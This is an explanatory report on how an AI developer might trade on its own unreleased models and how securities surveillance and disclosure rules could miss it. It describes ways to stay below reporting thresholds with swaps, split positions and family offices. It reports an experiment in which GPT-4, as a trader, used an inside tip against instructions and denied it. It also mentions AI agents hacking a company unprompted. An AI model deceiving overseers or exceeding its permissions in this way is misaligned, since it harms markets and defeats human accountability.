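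The best-known suspicion that an AI developer profited from trading on its own model concerns DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to predict markets. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia's chips in 2021. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to news that DeepSeek had apparently built a strong model cheaply. The investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether High-Flyer had made a fortune betting against Nvidia.

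Nobody has publicly established that it did. Levine (2025) suggested the same scheme as a joke in the Bloomberg newsletter *Money Stuff*, but he had no reason to believe that Liang had carried it out. High-Flyer trades on statistical patterns, and he thought a big bet on a single idea would be unusual for the fund. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek-Linked Quant Fund Caught Up in Kickback Scandal* (2025) reported an official investigation involving High-Flyer, but it concerned allegations that an executive had taken illegal payments from a brokerage's staff between 2018 and 2023.

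Levine thought the trade would have been legal in the United States, because neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer owed anyone a duty not to use information about its own model. He was less sure about other countries. Ackman also thought it "perfectly legal unless they lied about how much it cost".

Such a bet could easily have lost money, though, because a developer that knows exactly what its model can do may have no idea when other investors will notice. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week before the crash and published a paper on it two days later, but Nvidia's shares held up until the following Monday. Some observers attributed the fall partly to an essay that an independent analyst, Jeffrey Emanuel, published over the weekend. A trader whose options expired on the Friday before the crash would probably have lost everything they paid for them.

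### When an AI agent chose the trade

In all these examples, somebody at the developer decided to trade. If the developer only told an AI agent to make money, it may be hard to show that anyone intended to deceive. This makes little difference in the United States when the agent trades on the developer's own plans, because the trade is lawful even if the developer admits the reason for it. But it matters if the agent has used a customer's data.

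Poelzig, Dittrich and Manabat all discuss an experiment in which the safety group Apollo Research set up OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stock trader. The researchers told it not to trade on inside information, then gave it a tip about a coming merger. It bought the shares and, when asked, denied having used the tip. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the legal puzzle remains because the agent isn't a person whom a court can punish, and the people who deployed it had told it not to do this.

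Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarises a series of articles in which Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, argues that securities liability depends on being able to trace conduct to people and judge what they intended. The firm also quotes him as saying that market manipulation assumes somebody who means to mislead the market. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

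Michael and colleagues would look instead at the people around the model. The SEC could ask who approved its data, whether they knew that some of it was confidential, and whether anyone reviewed what the model did. Deliberately avoiding finding out would not protect employees, and a court might attribute their knowledge to the company. This approach seems to work well against a careless developer, but less well against one that properly secured the customer's records and whose agent found a way in. Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model, so courts have yet to rule on either situation.

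In Europe, Poelzig and Dittrich would attribute both the trade and the information to whoever uses the AI system, provided that the system took the information in. That would make liability easier to establish, perhaps too easy, because the user would have to prove that the information played no part in a decision that nobody can reconstruct. Poelzig and Dittrich therefore propose a "compliance by design" defence for users who took reasonable technical precautions to keep inside information out of the system. Fines and criminal penalties may still require proof of fault, and they doubt that prosecutors could prove it against someone who had no way to predict what the system would do.

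American courts also disagree about what it means to trade "on the basis of" a secret. Axelrod and Engelmyer explain that in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, the government need only show that the defendant knowingly possessed the information. In a criminal case, the Ninth Circuit has required proof that the defendant used it. The SEC adopted a rule in 2000 that favours the possession test, but some courts have ignored it, and more may do so now that the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Where the government has to prove use, Axelrod and Engelmyer worry that AI could supply an excuse. Someone with a secret could ask a chatbot for reasons to buy the share, then point to its analysis. A developer could run its own system on public data repeatedly until it recommended the trade the developer already wanted.

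An AI agent's logs could help investigators by showing which files it opened before it traded, which is better evidence than the agent's own explanation. Investigators might also rerun the agent without the customer's records to see whether it still made the trade. But the logs are only useful if someone keeps them. Brokers and investment advisers must have policies to prevent the misuse of confidential information, and the SEC can penalise them for poor controls even if nobody traded. A developer that trades only its own money is usually neither a broker nor an adviser, so it may have no such controls for the SEC to inspect.

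## What market surveillance records, and what it flags

A developer that trades with its own money may have no compliance records for the SEC to inspect, but its broker must report every order it places in listed shares and options. Those reports go into the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators have used to find someone suspected of making a few thousand dollars at a time. Regulators usually work backwards from an announcement that moved a price. If a developer's system forecasts better than other investors, its trades would be recorded just as completely, but regulators would often have no announcement to start from.

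### From an order to a customer number

Suppose a developer tells its broker to short 10,000 shares of a software company. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the broker must report when it received the order and where it sent it, and the next recipient must report receiving it. Each change, cancellation or partial fill needs its own report. A subsidiary of FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, collects the reports in a database and links them into a single history of the order. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

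The reports arrive quickly by the standards of disclosure law. Brokers and exchanges must file by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. Regulators can read the raw data a day later and a corrected, linked version six days after the trade. Any longer delay comes from regulators working out what to look for.

The database uses a customer number to follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker runs the customer's tax number through a formula and sends only the result, which a separate system then converts again. The same tax number produces the same customer number at every broker, so an analyst can see that a customer who bought shares through one broker also bought options through another. The method is less reliable for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several numbers. A developer that traded through three subsidiaries would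 presumably also have three numbers, since each subsidiary has its own tax number.

The SEC originally wanted the database to hold customers' names. It dropped Social Security numbers and birth dates in 2020, and in February 2025 it let brokers leave out the names and addresses of American individuals. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, extended that exemption to companies and foreigners, and let the exchanges delete the names they already had.

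To learn who is behind a customer number, an analyst must now find the linked accounts and ask each broker. Regulators make most requests for customer details through a system called electronic blue sheets. The brokers' answers include the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, but they cover only completed trades and don't use the audit trail's account codes, so somebody has to match the two sets of records. This is a modest obstacle for an investigator who already suspects an account, but it makes a chance discovery much less likely because an analyst scanning the data would never see an AI developer's name.

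Cost prompted some of the other changes. When the SEC approved the plan for the audit trail in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, and in March 2026 the SEC approved further cost cuts that let the exchanges delete all data after three years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the costs, and the replacement bars the exchanges from charging brokers after March 2028. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the audit trail and build something else.

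### Trades recorded elsewhere

The audit trail covers shares and options listed on American exchanges, and certain shares that trade outside them. A developer could make much the same bet with other instruments, which leave different records.

| What the developer trades | Where regulators could look |
|---|---|
| Listed shares and options | The audit trail, for every order and trade |
| Corporate bonds | FINRA's database of bond trades, and blue sheets for customers' names |
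| Cash-settled swaps on a share | Separate databases to which swap dealers report |
| Futures | The futures exchanges' own records, and daily reports of large positions |
| Shares in private companies | The companies' and brokers' own files, with no market-wide record of orders |
| Crypto tokens | Trading platforms' records and public blockchains |

If a developer bet against a software firm through a swap, the audit trail would contain no order from the developer. The bank that sold the swap might short the shares to protect itself, but those orders would appear under the bank's own identification number.

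A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A developer could use futures to bet on oil, electricity or a whole share index. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these markets, receives daily reports on every trader whose position reaches a threshold set for each product. For crude oil, the threshold has long been 350 contracts, or 350,000 barrels. The CFTC learns who holds each large position and can require the trader to describe its business and owners. The public sees only weekly totals for broad groups of traders.

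A separate SEC rule identifies the biggest traders of shares and options. Anyone whose trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month, must register with the SEC and give its brokers an identification number. Trades made through companies that the trader controls count toward these totals, so splitting trades among subsidiaries doesn't avoid registration. A developer that shorted $200 million of software shares in a calendar month would have to register. But one that sold $8 million every trading day would stay below both dollar thresholds, and could sell about $2 billion of shares over a year without registering. The audit trail no longer has to include the identification numbers, so analysts must get them from brokers.

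European regulators start with more information about the customer. Investment firms in the EU and the UK must report completed trades, including swaps on listed shares, and identify the customer by the end of the next working day. They must also tell the regulator if they suspect insider dealing. A developer that traded in its own name would therefore be identifiable from the first trade report, although routine reports leave out unfilled orders.

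### Working backwards from an announcement

Insider-trading investigations often begin with news that moved a price, such as a takeover announcement that lifts the target's shares by 30%. Analysts then look for accounts that bought the target's shares or options shortly before the news. They pay more attention to someone who bought options for the first time three days earlier than to a pension fund making a routine purchase. A single well-timed trade rarely proves much, since someone buys almost every stock almost every day.

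Comparing trades across several takeovers narrows the list of suspicious accounts. Suppose there are 50 million accounts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of buying by luck shortly before any given takeover. About 50,000 accounts would buy before one given deal, about 50 before two given deals, and probably none before all three. Real investors are less random than this, and some specialise in guessing takeover targets, but an account that keeps buying the right company just before the news soon stands out.

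Investigators then look for a connection between the trader and someone who knew about the deal. FINRA asks the companies who knew and when, and may ask those people whether they recognise the traders' names. FX News Group's *SEC announces settled order for insider trading charges* describes a case in which the connection was a spouse. Nipun Kumar Jami's spouse worked on mergers at the software company Adobe, and he learned on November 7, 2025 that Adobe was about to buy another software company, Semrush. Adobe announced the deal twelve days later.

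The SEC's Market Abuse Unit used audit-trail data to find the trades behind the agency's case against Chetram Balli, filed on November 12, 2026. Balli was a document-processing specialist who had worked at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore since 1989. The SEC accuses him of trading on clients' merger plans at least eight times between May 2025 and October 2026, for a profit of about $55,000, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Charges Law Firm Worker in $55,000 Insider Case* (2026), which summarises the SEC's release.

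Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day, with different figures. They alleged that Balli had traded ahead of at least five deals, including Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and made more than $70,000 (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*). Within days he was discussing a plea deal (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee considers plea deal after insider trading charges*).

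By the SEC's figures, Balli made about $7,000 a trade, so keeping the profits small gave him little protection. The SEC charged him within about six weeks of the last alleged trade, but by then the alleged trading had gone on for well over a year. The SEC did not describe its analytical methods, as AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell which trade first attracted attention or how many similar traders the same analysis missed.

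Other recent cases also involve repeated trades. The SEC (2026) accuses JianQing Li, a former investment analyst, of insider trading in at least twelve healthcare companies between February 2024 and October 2025. Ryan Squillante, the head of equity trading at an investment firm, settled SEC (2025) allegations that he had made about $216,965 from trades in at least ten companies.

A bigger scheme took longer to reach court. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Nicolo Nourafchan, a lawyer, and Robert Yadgarov alleges that they ran a group that made millions of dollars from lawyers' tips between about 2018 and 2024. Under the new three-year limit, the exchanges could have deleted the audit-trail data for most of that period by the time the SEC sued in May 2026. Brokers must keep some of the same records for six years, but investigators would have to request them.

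### How much insider trading goes unprosecuted

Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements*, studied 1,859 American takeovers between 1996 and 2012. They compared trading in options on each target before the announcement with the amount they would normally expect, and found unusually heavy trading before about a quarter of the deals. More than half of this unusual trading seemed unlikely to have innocent causes such as rumours or press reports. The SEC had brought insider-trading cases over about 8% of the deals. Even if all those cases involved deals with unusual trading, about two-thirds of the deals with unusual trading led to no case.

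Patel and Putniņš, in *How Much Insider Trading Really Happens in Stock Markets?*, try to estimate how much insider trading goes undetected. A prosecution requires that somebody traded illegally and that the authorities caught them. Some factors, such as how much a secret is worth, mainly affect whether people break the law. Others, such as the regulator's resources, mainly affect whether they get caught. By modelling both steps together, Patel and Putniņš estimate that insider trading happens before about one in five mergers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that there is at least four times as much of it as prosecutions show. These estimates depend on separating the two kinds of factor correctly, which is hard to check because nobody has a list of the undetected cases.

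Both studies use data from before the exchanges finished building the audit trail in 2024, so regulators may catch more now. But both measure trading ahead of particular announcements, which is the kind surveillance is most likely to detect.

### When there is no announcement

Suppose a developer's internal system predicts that a software firm will lose most of its customers over the next two years. The developer shorts the firm's shares a little at a time, and the price falls for eighteen months as contracts lapse and forecasts drop. An analyst could check who was short before one bad earnings report, but by then many ordinary investors would have been pessimistic too. The developer gained its advantage by trading a year earlier, when there was no news to investigate.

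A short sale just before a product launch is easier to find. Analysts investigating the sharp fall in legal-data shares in February 2026 could have searched for accounts that had recently shorted them. If the company whose product caused the fall had owned one of those accounts, it would have been an obvious suspect, whether or not the trade was legal.

Many small advantages can also add up without attracting attention. If a system made 10,000 trades, each as likely to win as lose, it would win about 5,000 by chance. Winning 5,300 would be six standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. But each trade would look ordinary, and an analyst would find the pattern only by adding up one customer's results over the whole period. The SEC describes the customer number as a tool for regulators with "a specific regulatory purpose", and winning 53% of trades is not an offence.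 Established firms that trade on statistical patterns may have similar records.

A system that could predict takeovers from public data would be more likely to trigger the usual surveillance alerts. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* notes that a model can produce insights as valuable as inside information without receiving any. If a developer bought shares before eight takeovers, its trading would look much like what the SEC alleges against Balli, and investigators would start looking for the source of its information. They might find too many possible sources if law firms and banks use the developer's models to process their documents, because the developer would then be connected to a large share of all deals. To show that its system had used only public data, the developer would probably have to give investigators the system's logs, which is one of the few ways ordinary surveillance could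 lead officials to the model itself.

Regulators could also create an alert for unusually successful trading of any kind. If 10 of 10,000 accounts were trading on a hidden AI lead, an alert that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag 8 of the 10, along with about 200 other accounts. Only about 4% of the alerts, or 1 in 26, would be correct.

If luck caused the false alarms, running the alert again on the next quarter's trades would remove most of them. About 6 of the 8 accounts of interest would trigger it again, compared with only about 4 of the 200 others. But if the false alarms come from funds that are good at trading, the second test will probably remove few of them, because those funds are likely to trade well next quarter too. Repeating the test works better against insider trading because honest investors rarely guess the timing of secret deals correctly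 again and again.

### Bets on AI releases

Prediction markets give investigators a clear event to work back from. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people can buy a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a particular product by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. Someone who pays 20 cents for a contract and is right makes 80 cents. Employees of an AI developer may know the release date well before the public does.

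In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also described an analysis by Unusual Whales, a company that tracks trading data, which found that 13 accounts with no trading history had together bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI controlled the accounts. One person could have opened all 13, or several people could have acted on the same rumour.

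Outsiders could do this analysis because Polymarket's international exchange records its bets on a public blockchain. Anyone can search it for new accounts that make large, well-timed bets, but the accounts carry codes instead of names. Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, checks its customers' identities but doesn't publish their individual trades. Kalshi can therefore look up a suspicious customer at once, but outsiders are much less likely to spot one.

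The CFTC's enforcement staff warned in February 2026 that the agency would pursue insider trading on the exchanges it regulates. In March, the agency asked for comments on possible new rules for prediction markets.

These bets could give outsiders a little warning of an unreleased system. If new accounts suddenly bet heavily that a developer will launch something this week, the contract's price rises publicly. This only works if a release is planned and someone has created a contract on it. If a developer keeps its best system for its own use, its staff have no release date to bet on.

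## Reports of large holdings, and how swaps and shell companies avoid them

A developer that buys more than 5% of a listed American company must publish its own name, which the audit trail no longer has to include. It must also publish a list of its American shares every three months once they are worth $100 million. But both rules apply only to holders of shares or options, and a developer can profit from changes in a share price without holding either.

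| Report | Who files | Due | Who reads it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D | Holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | 5 business days after crossing 5% | The public | In force |
| Schedule 13G | Holders of more than 5% who don't seek control | 5 business days after crossing 5%, or 45 days after the quarter ends for most institutions | The public | In force |
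| Form 13F | Managers of at least $100 million in US-listed shares and options | 45 days after the quarter ends | The public | In force |
| Form PF | Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Quarterly or yearly, depending on size | Regulators | In force, but the SEC and CFTC have delayed an expanded version and proposed exempting many filers |
| Form SHO | Managers with large short positions | Monthly | Regulators, with totals for the public | Suspended until January 2028 |

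### Crossing 5%

Until 2024 an investor had ten days to report a stake above 5%. The deadline is now five business days, according to National Law Review's *Updated Filing Deadlines for Schedules 13D and 13G* (2025), so a developer whose stake in a turbine manufacturer passes 5% on a Monday must file a Schedule 13D by the following Monday. The filing must state how many shares the developer holds, where the money came from and what it plans to do with the company. The developer can keep buying before it files, although a large enough stake may also need a premerger notification.

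An investor who doesn't want to influence control of the company may file the shorter Schedule 13G, which doesn't require investors to disclose their plans. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made the 13G harder to use, so an investor who threatens to vote against directors unless the company changes course may now have to file a 13D.

Filing late can be profitable. Elon Musk's stake in Twitter passed 5% on March 14, 2022, and he should have reported it by March 24. He reported it on April 4, and the shares rose 27% that day. The SEC sued him in January 2025, alleging that he had saved at least $150 million by buying from shareholders who didn't know about his stake.

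### The quarterly snapshot

Form 13F can reveal small stakes because it has no 5% threshold. It applies to companies that invest their own money as well as to funds, so an AI developer with a big enough portfolio would have to file. Nvidia's February 2024 filing revealed a stake of less than $4 million in the voice-AI company SoundHound, whose shares rose by about two-thirds the next day.

Managers have 45 days after the end of each quarter to file, according to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Files Quarterly Investment Disclosure*. Leaving aside weekends and holidays, shares that a developer buys on January 1 and still holds on March 31 appear in a filing by May 15, 134 days after the purchase, but they never appear if it sells them on March 30.

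A new filer may have much longer, because its first report covers the end of the calendar year in which its holdings first reach $100 million. A developer that reaches that amount in January 2027 would not have to file until February 14, 2028, and would then list only what it held on December 31, 2027. Shares it bought on January 1, 2027 could stay out of its reports for 409 days.

Managers can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for a while. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway did this while buying shares in the insurer Chubb. It revealed the $6.7 billion stake in May 2024, after leaving it out of its two previous filings.

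### Reports for regulators

Advisers to private funds use Form PF to tell regulators how much the funds borrow, who lends to them and broadly how they invest. Since December 2023, advisers to the largest hedge funds have also had to report extreme losses and some margin problems within 72 hours. The SEC and the CFTC agreed in February 2024 to ask for more detail, but they have postponed the new version of the form four times. Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date* (2026) gives the latest compliance date as July 1, 2027.

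They may require fewer advisers to file the form before then. In April 2026 the two agencies proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. They estimate that nearly half of current filers could stop, while the rest would still account for more than 90% of the funds' gross assets (Orrick, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that earlier changes had burdened advisers, often without producing data that regulators used. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports that Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, had objected to an earlier delay to changes to the form, saying that its purpose was "to write them out of existence".

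The dispute would hardly affect a developer that trades only its own money, because it advises no private fund and so files no Form PF. The rules on short positions would affect it more. Managers would report their short sales to the SEC every month on Form SHO, and the SEC would publish totals for each stock without naming anyone (Barnes & Thornburg's *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC Securities Lending and Short Sale Disclosure Rules*).

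In August 2025 a federal appeals court sent this rule and a related one on securities lending back to the SEC because the SEC had not properly considered their combined cost. The court left both rules in place, according to Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC's Securities Lending and Short Position Reporting Rules* (2025). But that December the SEC excused managers from filing until January 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review. The SEC can't abandon short-sale disclosure, because Congress required it in 2010. For now the public sees only the total number of each company's shares sold short, which brokers report twice a month.

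Even if Form SHO takes effect unchanged, a developer could stay below its threshold. For most companies, a manager must report an average short position of at least $10 million or 2.5% of the shares. A developer that split a $200 million short position equally among 25 large software firms would have $8 million in each and report nothing. The EU uses a different test that counts derivatives, and it publishes the names of investors who are short at least 0.5% of a company. The UK legislated in 2025 to replace published names with anonymous totals.

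### Profit without ownership

For Schedule 13D, a beneficial owner is someone who can vote a share, decide whether to sell it, or acquire it within 60 days. Someone who only profits from the share doesn't count. Suppose a chip supplier is worth $10 billion. A developer buys 4.9% of its shares for $490 million, then signs cash-settled swaps with several banks on another $1.5 billion of shares. If the supplier's price rises by 20%, the developer gains $398 million, as it would if it owned 19.9% of the company. It doesn't have to file a 13D, and its 13F would list only the $490 million.

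If the banks buy the $1.5 billion of shares to protect themselves, as they usually do, the supplier sees several well-known banks among its shareholders, which is not unusual. The developer can't vote those shares, but it could later end the swaps and buy the shares from the banks. It would then have to report them.

In 2008 a federal judge in New York ruled that the hedge fund TCI had used swaps on shares of the railway company CSX to avoid reporting its stake, and treated it as the shares' beneficial owner. In 2011 an appeals court could not agree on whether he was right. The SEC proposed in 2022 to count cash-settled derivatives as beneficial ownership when the holder wanted to influence control of the company, but the next year it issued guidance instead. Under the guidance, a swap counts if it gives the holder power over the shares or is part of a plan to evade reporting. The SEC's *Modernization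 of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* also clarified that investors who already have to file a 13D must describe their derivatives in it, but an investor who owns 4.9% of the shares doesn't have to file one.

Since 2009, Britain has counted cash-settled swaps on British companies' shares toward the holdings investors must disclose, starting at 3% of the votes. The EU has had a similar rule since 2015. If the chip supplier were listed in London, the developer would have had to disclose its position long before it reached 19.9%.

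### Archegos

Bill Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 after trading on inside information. He then turned it into Archegos, a firm that managed his own fortune. In March 2020 Archegos had about $1.5 billion. A year later it had about $36 billion, and its positions totaled roughly $160 billion.

Most of this was in swaps on a small group of companies, including the broadcasters ViacomCBS and Discovery and the Chinese tutoring firm GSX Techedu. When Archegos signed a new swap, its bank bought shares, which pushed the price up. Archegos then used the profit on its earlier swaps as collateral for more. Prosecutors later said Hwang had moved from shares into swaps to avoid the 5% report, and that at one point his firm secretly controlled more than half of ViacomCBS's shares.

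Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos but little about Archegos's other positions. Credit Suisse had more than $20 billion of positions with Archegos. For many of the swaps, it held collateral worth about 7.5% of their value, so an 8% fall in the share price could use up all of it. Its staff knew that the positions were large and concentrated, and they asked what Archegos held elsewhere, but Archegos's employees misled them. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Nomura, UBS and others had sold Archegos swaps on many of the same shares.

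On March 22, 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares. Its share price fell from about $100 that day to $48 that Friday. The banks demanded more security, which Archegos could not provide. On a call that Thursday, Archegos told them it had about $120 billion of positions left and no more than $10 billion of its own money. Some of the banks discussed selling slowly together, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley began selling large blocks of shares. Credit Suisse was slower and lost $5.5 billion. Nomura lost $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS lost about $0.9 billion each.

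No American regulator had seen the whole position. Archegos filed no Form PF, Form 13F doesn't cover swaps, and dealers didn't have to report share swaps to the SEC's databases until November 2021. European banks already had to report theirs. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, used those reports in 2022 to show how Archegos had built up its positions, but nobody had used them to warn of the danger in time.

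A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2021 the SEC proposed requiring anyone with a very large position in share swaps to publish it by the next business day, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. American regulators can now find a position like Archegos's in the swap databases if they add up one customer's contracts with every dealer, but the public still can't.

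The public also learned about Archegos's holdings only because the fund lost money. If Hwang had borrowed much less and sold gradually before the price fell, the banks would have had no losses to explain. A developer with accurate forecasts and plenty of its own cash could do the same.

### Renaissance's basket options

Contracts called basket options, like swaps, can leave shares in a bank's name. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge-fund firm known for its statistical trading, used them. Deutsche Bank or Barclays opened an account in its own name and supplied most of the money. Renaissance used its computers to choose what the account bought and sold, often making more than 100,000 trades a day. Renaissance's fund held an option that paid it the account's profits.

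On paper, the bank owned thousands of constantly changing positions and the fund owned a single option. The fund held the option for more than a year, then paid the lower tax rate for long-term investments, although its profits came from trades that often lasted only minutes. The arrangement also let the fund control positions worth up to 20 times its own money, compared with about twice under the ordinary limits on borrowing from a broker.

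Banks had been selling these options since 1998. The tax authorities objected to such contracts in a 2010 memo, but the public learned the details only in July 2014, when a Senate subcommittee published the findings of its inquiry. The subcommittee estimated that Renaissance had made about $34 billion in trading profits through the options and avoided more than $6 billion in tax. Senior people at the firm settled with the tax authorities in 2021.

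Renaissance seems to have mainly wanted lower taxes and more borrowing, rather than to hide its trades from other investors. But its case shows how long a very profitable trader can use an unusual structure before the public hears about it. The senators had subpoenas, the banks' internal documents and a specific question about tax. They didn't need to learn how Renaissance's computers made its profits to work out how it classified them. Investigators looking into an AI developer's taxes might also stop before learning how it made its money.

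### Family offices and shell companies

Archegos didn't have to file Form PF because it was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money and doesn't offer its services to the public. In 2010 Congress required most hedge-fund managers to register with the SEC but excluded family offices. Family offices still have to file Schedules 13D and 13G and Form 13F. After Archegos collapsed, a House committee approved a bill to make larger family offices register, but Congress never passed it.

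The exemption matters more to a developer's founders than to the developer, which does not file Form PF anyway. A founder who traded through a family office would give regulators less information than one who put the same money into a hedge fund. American insider-trading law may allow the people who control a developer to authorise one another to trade on its secrets. If it does, family offices would be a convenient way to make those trades.

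A developer could also divide its shares among shell companies, which have no business of their own, but it would still have a duty to report. If five shells each hold 4% of a supplier and the developer controls them all, it is the beneficial owner of 20% and must file a 13D. The shells only make a failure to file harder to discover, so a careful developer would probably prefer swaps, which may let it avoid the report legally.

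Congress tried to make shell companies easier to trace with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so an American founder's Delaware shell does not have to report its owner. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, but they can leave out their American owners.

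This change probably matters less for a developer than for its founders. The original law exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and over $5 million in American sales, and their wholly owned subsidiaries, so most of a large developer's shells would have been exempt anyway. The public also could never search the register.

Investigators can still ask a shell's bank or broker, which normally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it, but they need to know which shell to ask about. Anyone can search the UK's online register for the people who control a British company, although its accuracy depends on what companies report.

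### When the other side discloses

OpenAI's deal with the chip maker AMD became public because AMD is listed. On October 6, 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would use enough of its chips to draw six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy new shares from the company) for up to 160 million shares, about 10% of AMD, at one cent each. AMD's share price rose about 24% that day.

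OpenAI did not yet have to file a 5% report because it could not acquire the shares within 60 days. Its right to them depended on installing the chips and on AMD's share price reaching a series of targets of up to $600. But a listed company such as AMD generally must report an important contract or a large private issue of its own shares within four business days. An outsider could therefore learn how much computing power OpenAI expected to need, and how large a stake it might end up with, without any filing from OpenAI.

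This works when a developer deals directly with the listed company. If OpenAI had bought 4.9% of AMD from other investors on the stock exchange, AMD would have had no contract to report and might not have known who the buyer was. An unlisted supplier with a contract like AMD's could have kept it secret.

### What Situational Awareness's filings revealed

The hedge fund Situational Awareness has made the sort of bets that a developer with an unreleased AI lead might make. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 to profit from rapid progress in AI. The totals in its 13F filings rose from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $13.7 billion in March 2026, according to Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*. Aschenbrenner's followers studied these filings for clues about which AI shares to buy, according to Son's *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge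 fund* (2026).

They could learn from the filings which memory-chip makers, data-centre operators and power suppliers Aschenbrenner favoured. But the total was a poor guide to how much money he had at stake, because managers report an option at the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option cost. Options made up $9.8 billion of the March total, and SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* puts the fund's actual American shares at $3.86 billion.

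The filing also left out short sales, swaps, private companies and foreign shares, as *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) noted in May. When AI shares fell in July, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the fund, that it had lost heavily on the Korean chip maker SK Hynix and on short positions in software companies such as Adobe. The 13F did not show those short positions.

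The fund had borrowed heavily, and sold its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at the end of July. Son reports that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. Its 13F for June came out in mid-August. By then the portfolio it listed had already collapsed, as Richmond (2026) describes in *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled*. The $11 billion bet was on just two companies, Micron and Sandisk.

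The fund's next 13F showed a 92% fall in reported holdings, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). The fund had sold everything in July and started buying again in September, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports. But anyone who compared only the June and September filings might have concluded that Aschenbrenner had sold most of his shares and kept the rest. The new holdings included more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares fell 58% in October. The filing can't show whether the fund still owned those shares in October.

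Situational Awareness must also register as an adviser because it manages other people's money. HedgeFundsList reproduces its registration data from April 2026, which lists four banks as its main brokers and $9.3 billion in assets. The SEC currently requires its most detailed reports from hedge-fund advisers with at least $1.5 billion, but it has proposed raising that threshold to $10 billion. Under the proposal, Situational Awareness might not have had to file these reports until shortly before its collapse.

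In August the SEC sent subpoenas to major banks about the fund's trading (Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*). The subpoenas don't mean anyone broke the law, and the fund said it would cooperate. The banks can give the SEC the dates, swaps and short sales that a 13F leaves out.

None of these records would show whether Aschenbrenner knew something about unreleased AI. He had published his forecasts in a 165-page essay before he started the fund, and a reader of the essay could have bought much the same shares. The fund had gained more than 1,000% before its losses, so its returns might have looked like evidence of secret knowledge in June, but much weaker evidence in August.

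## What a company must tell investors about its internal AI

Holdings reports list only what an investor owns, but a publicly traded AI developer must also describe its own business. That description is the most likely place for a company to mention an unreleased AI lead explicitly. However, American law mainly requires the company to report on its finances, contracts and risks. It can usually keep a research advance secret, as long as the omission doesn't make its other statements misleading.

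### The required reports

A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with its accounts, main risks and plans for the money. Once listed, it files an annual report on Form 10-K and three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. These include signing an important contract outside its ordinary business, completing a large acquisition and changing auditors, but not finishing a new AI model.

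A company's accounts give its total research spending but needn't divide it by project. Managers must also discuss any known trend that is reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or profit. A developer that planned to stop selling its best models would probably have to mention the plan, because its sales would fall. One that held back a single experimental model and kept selling the others might have no such trend to discuss.

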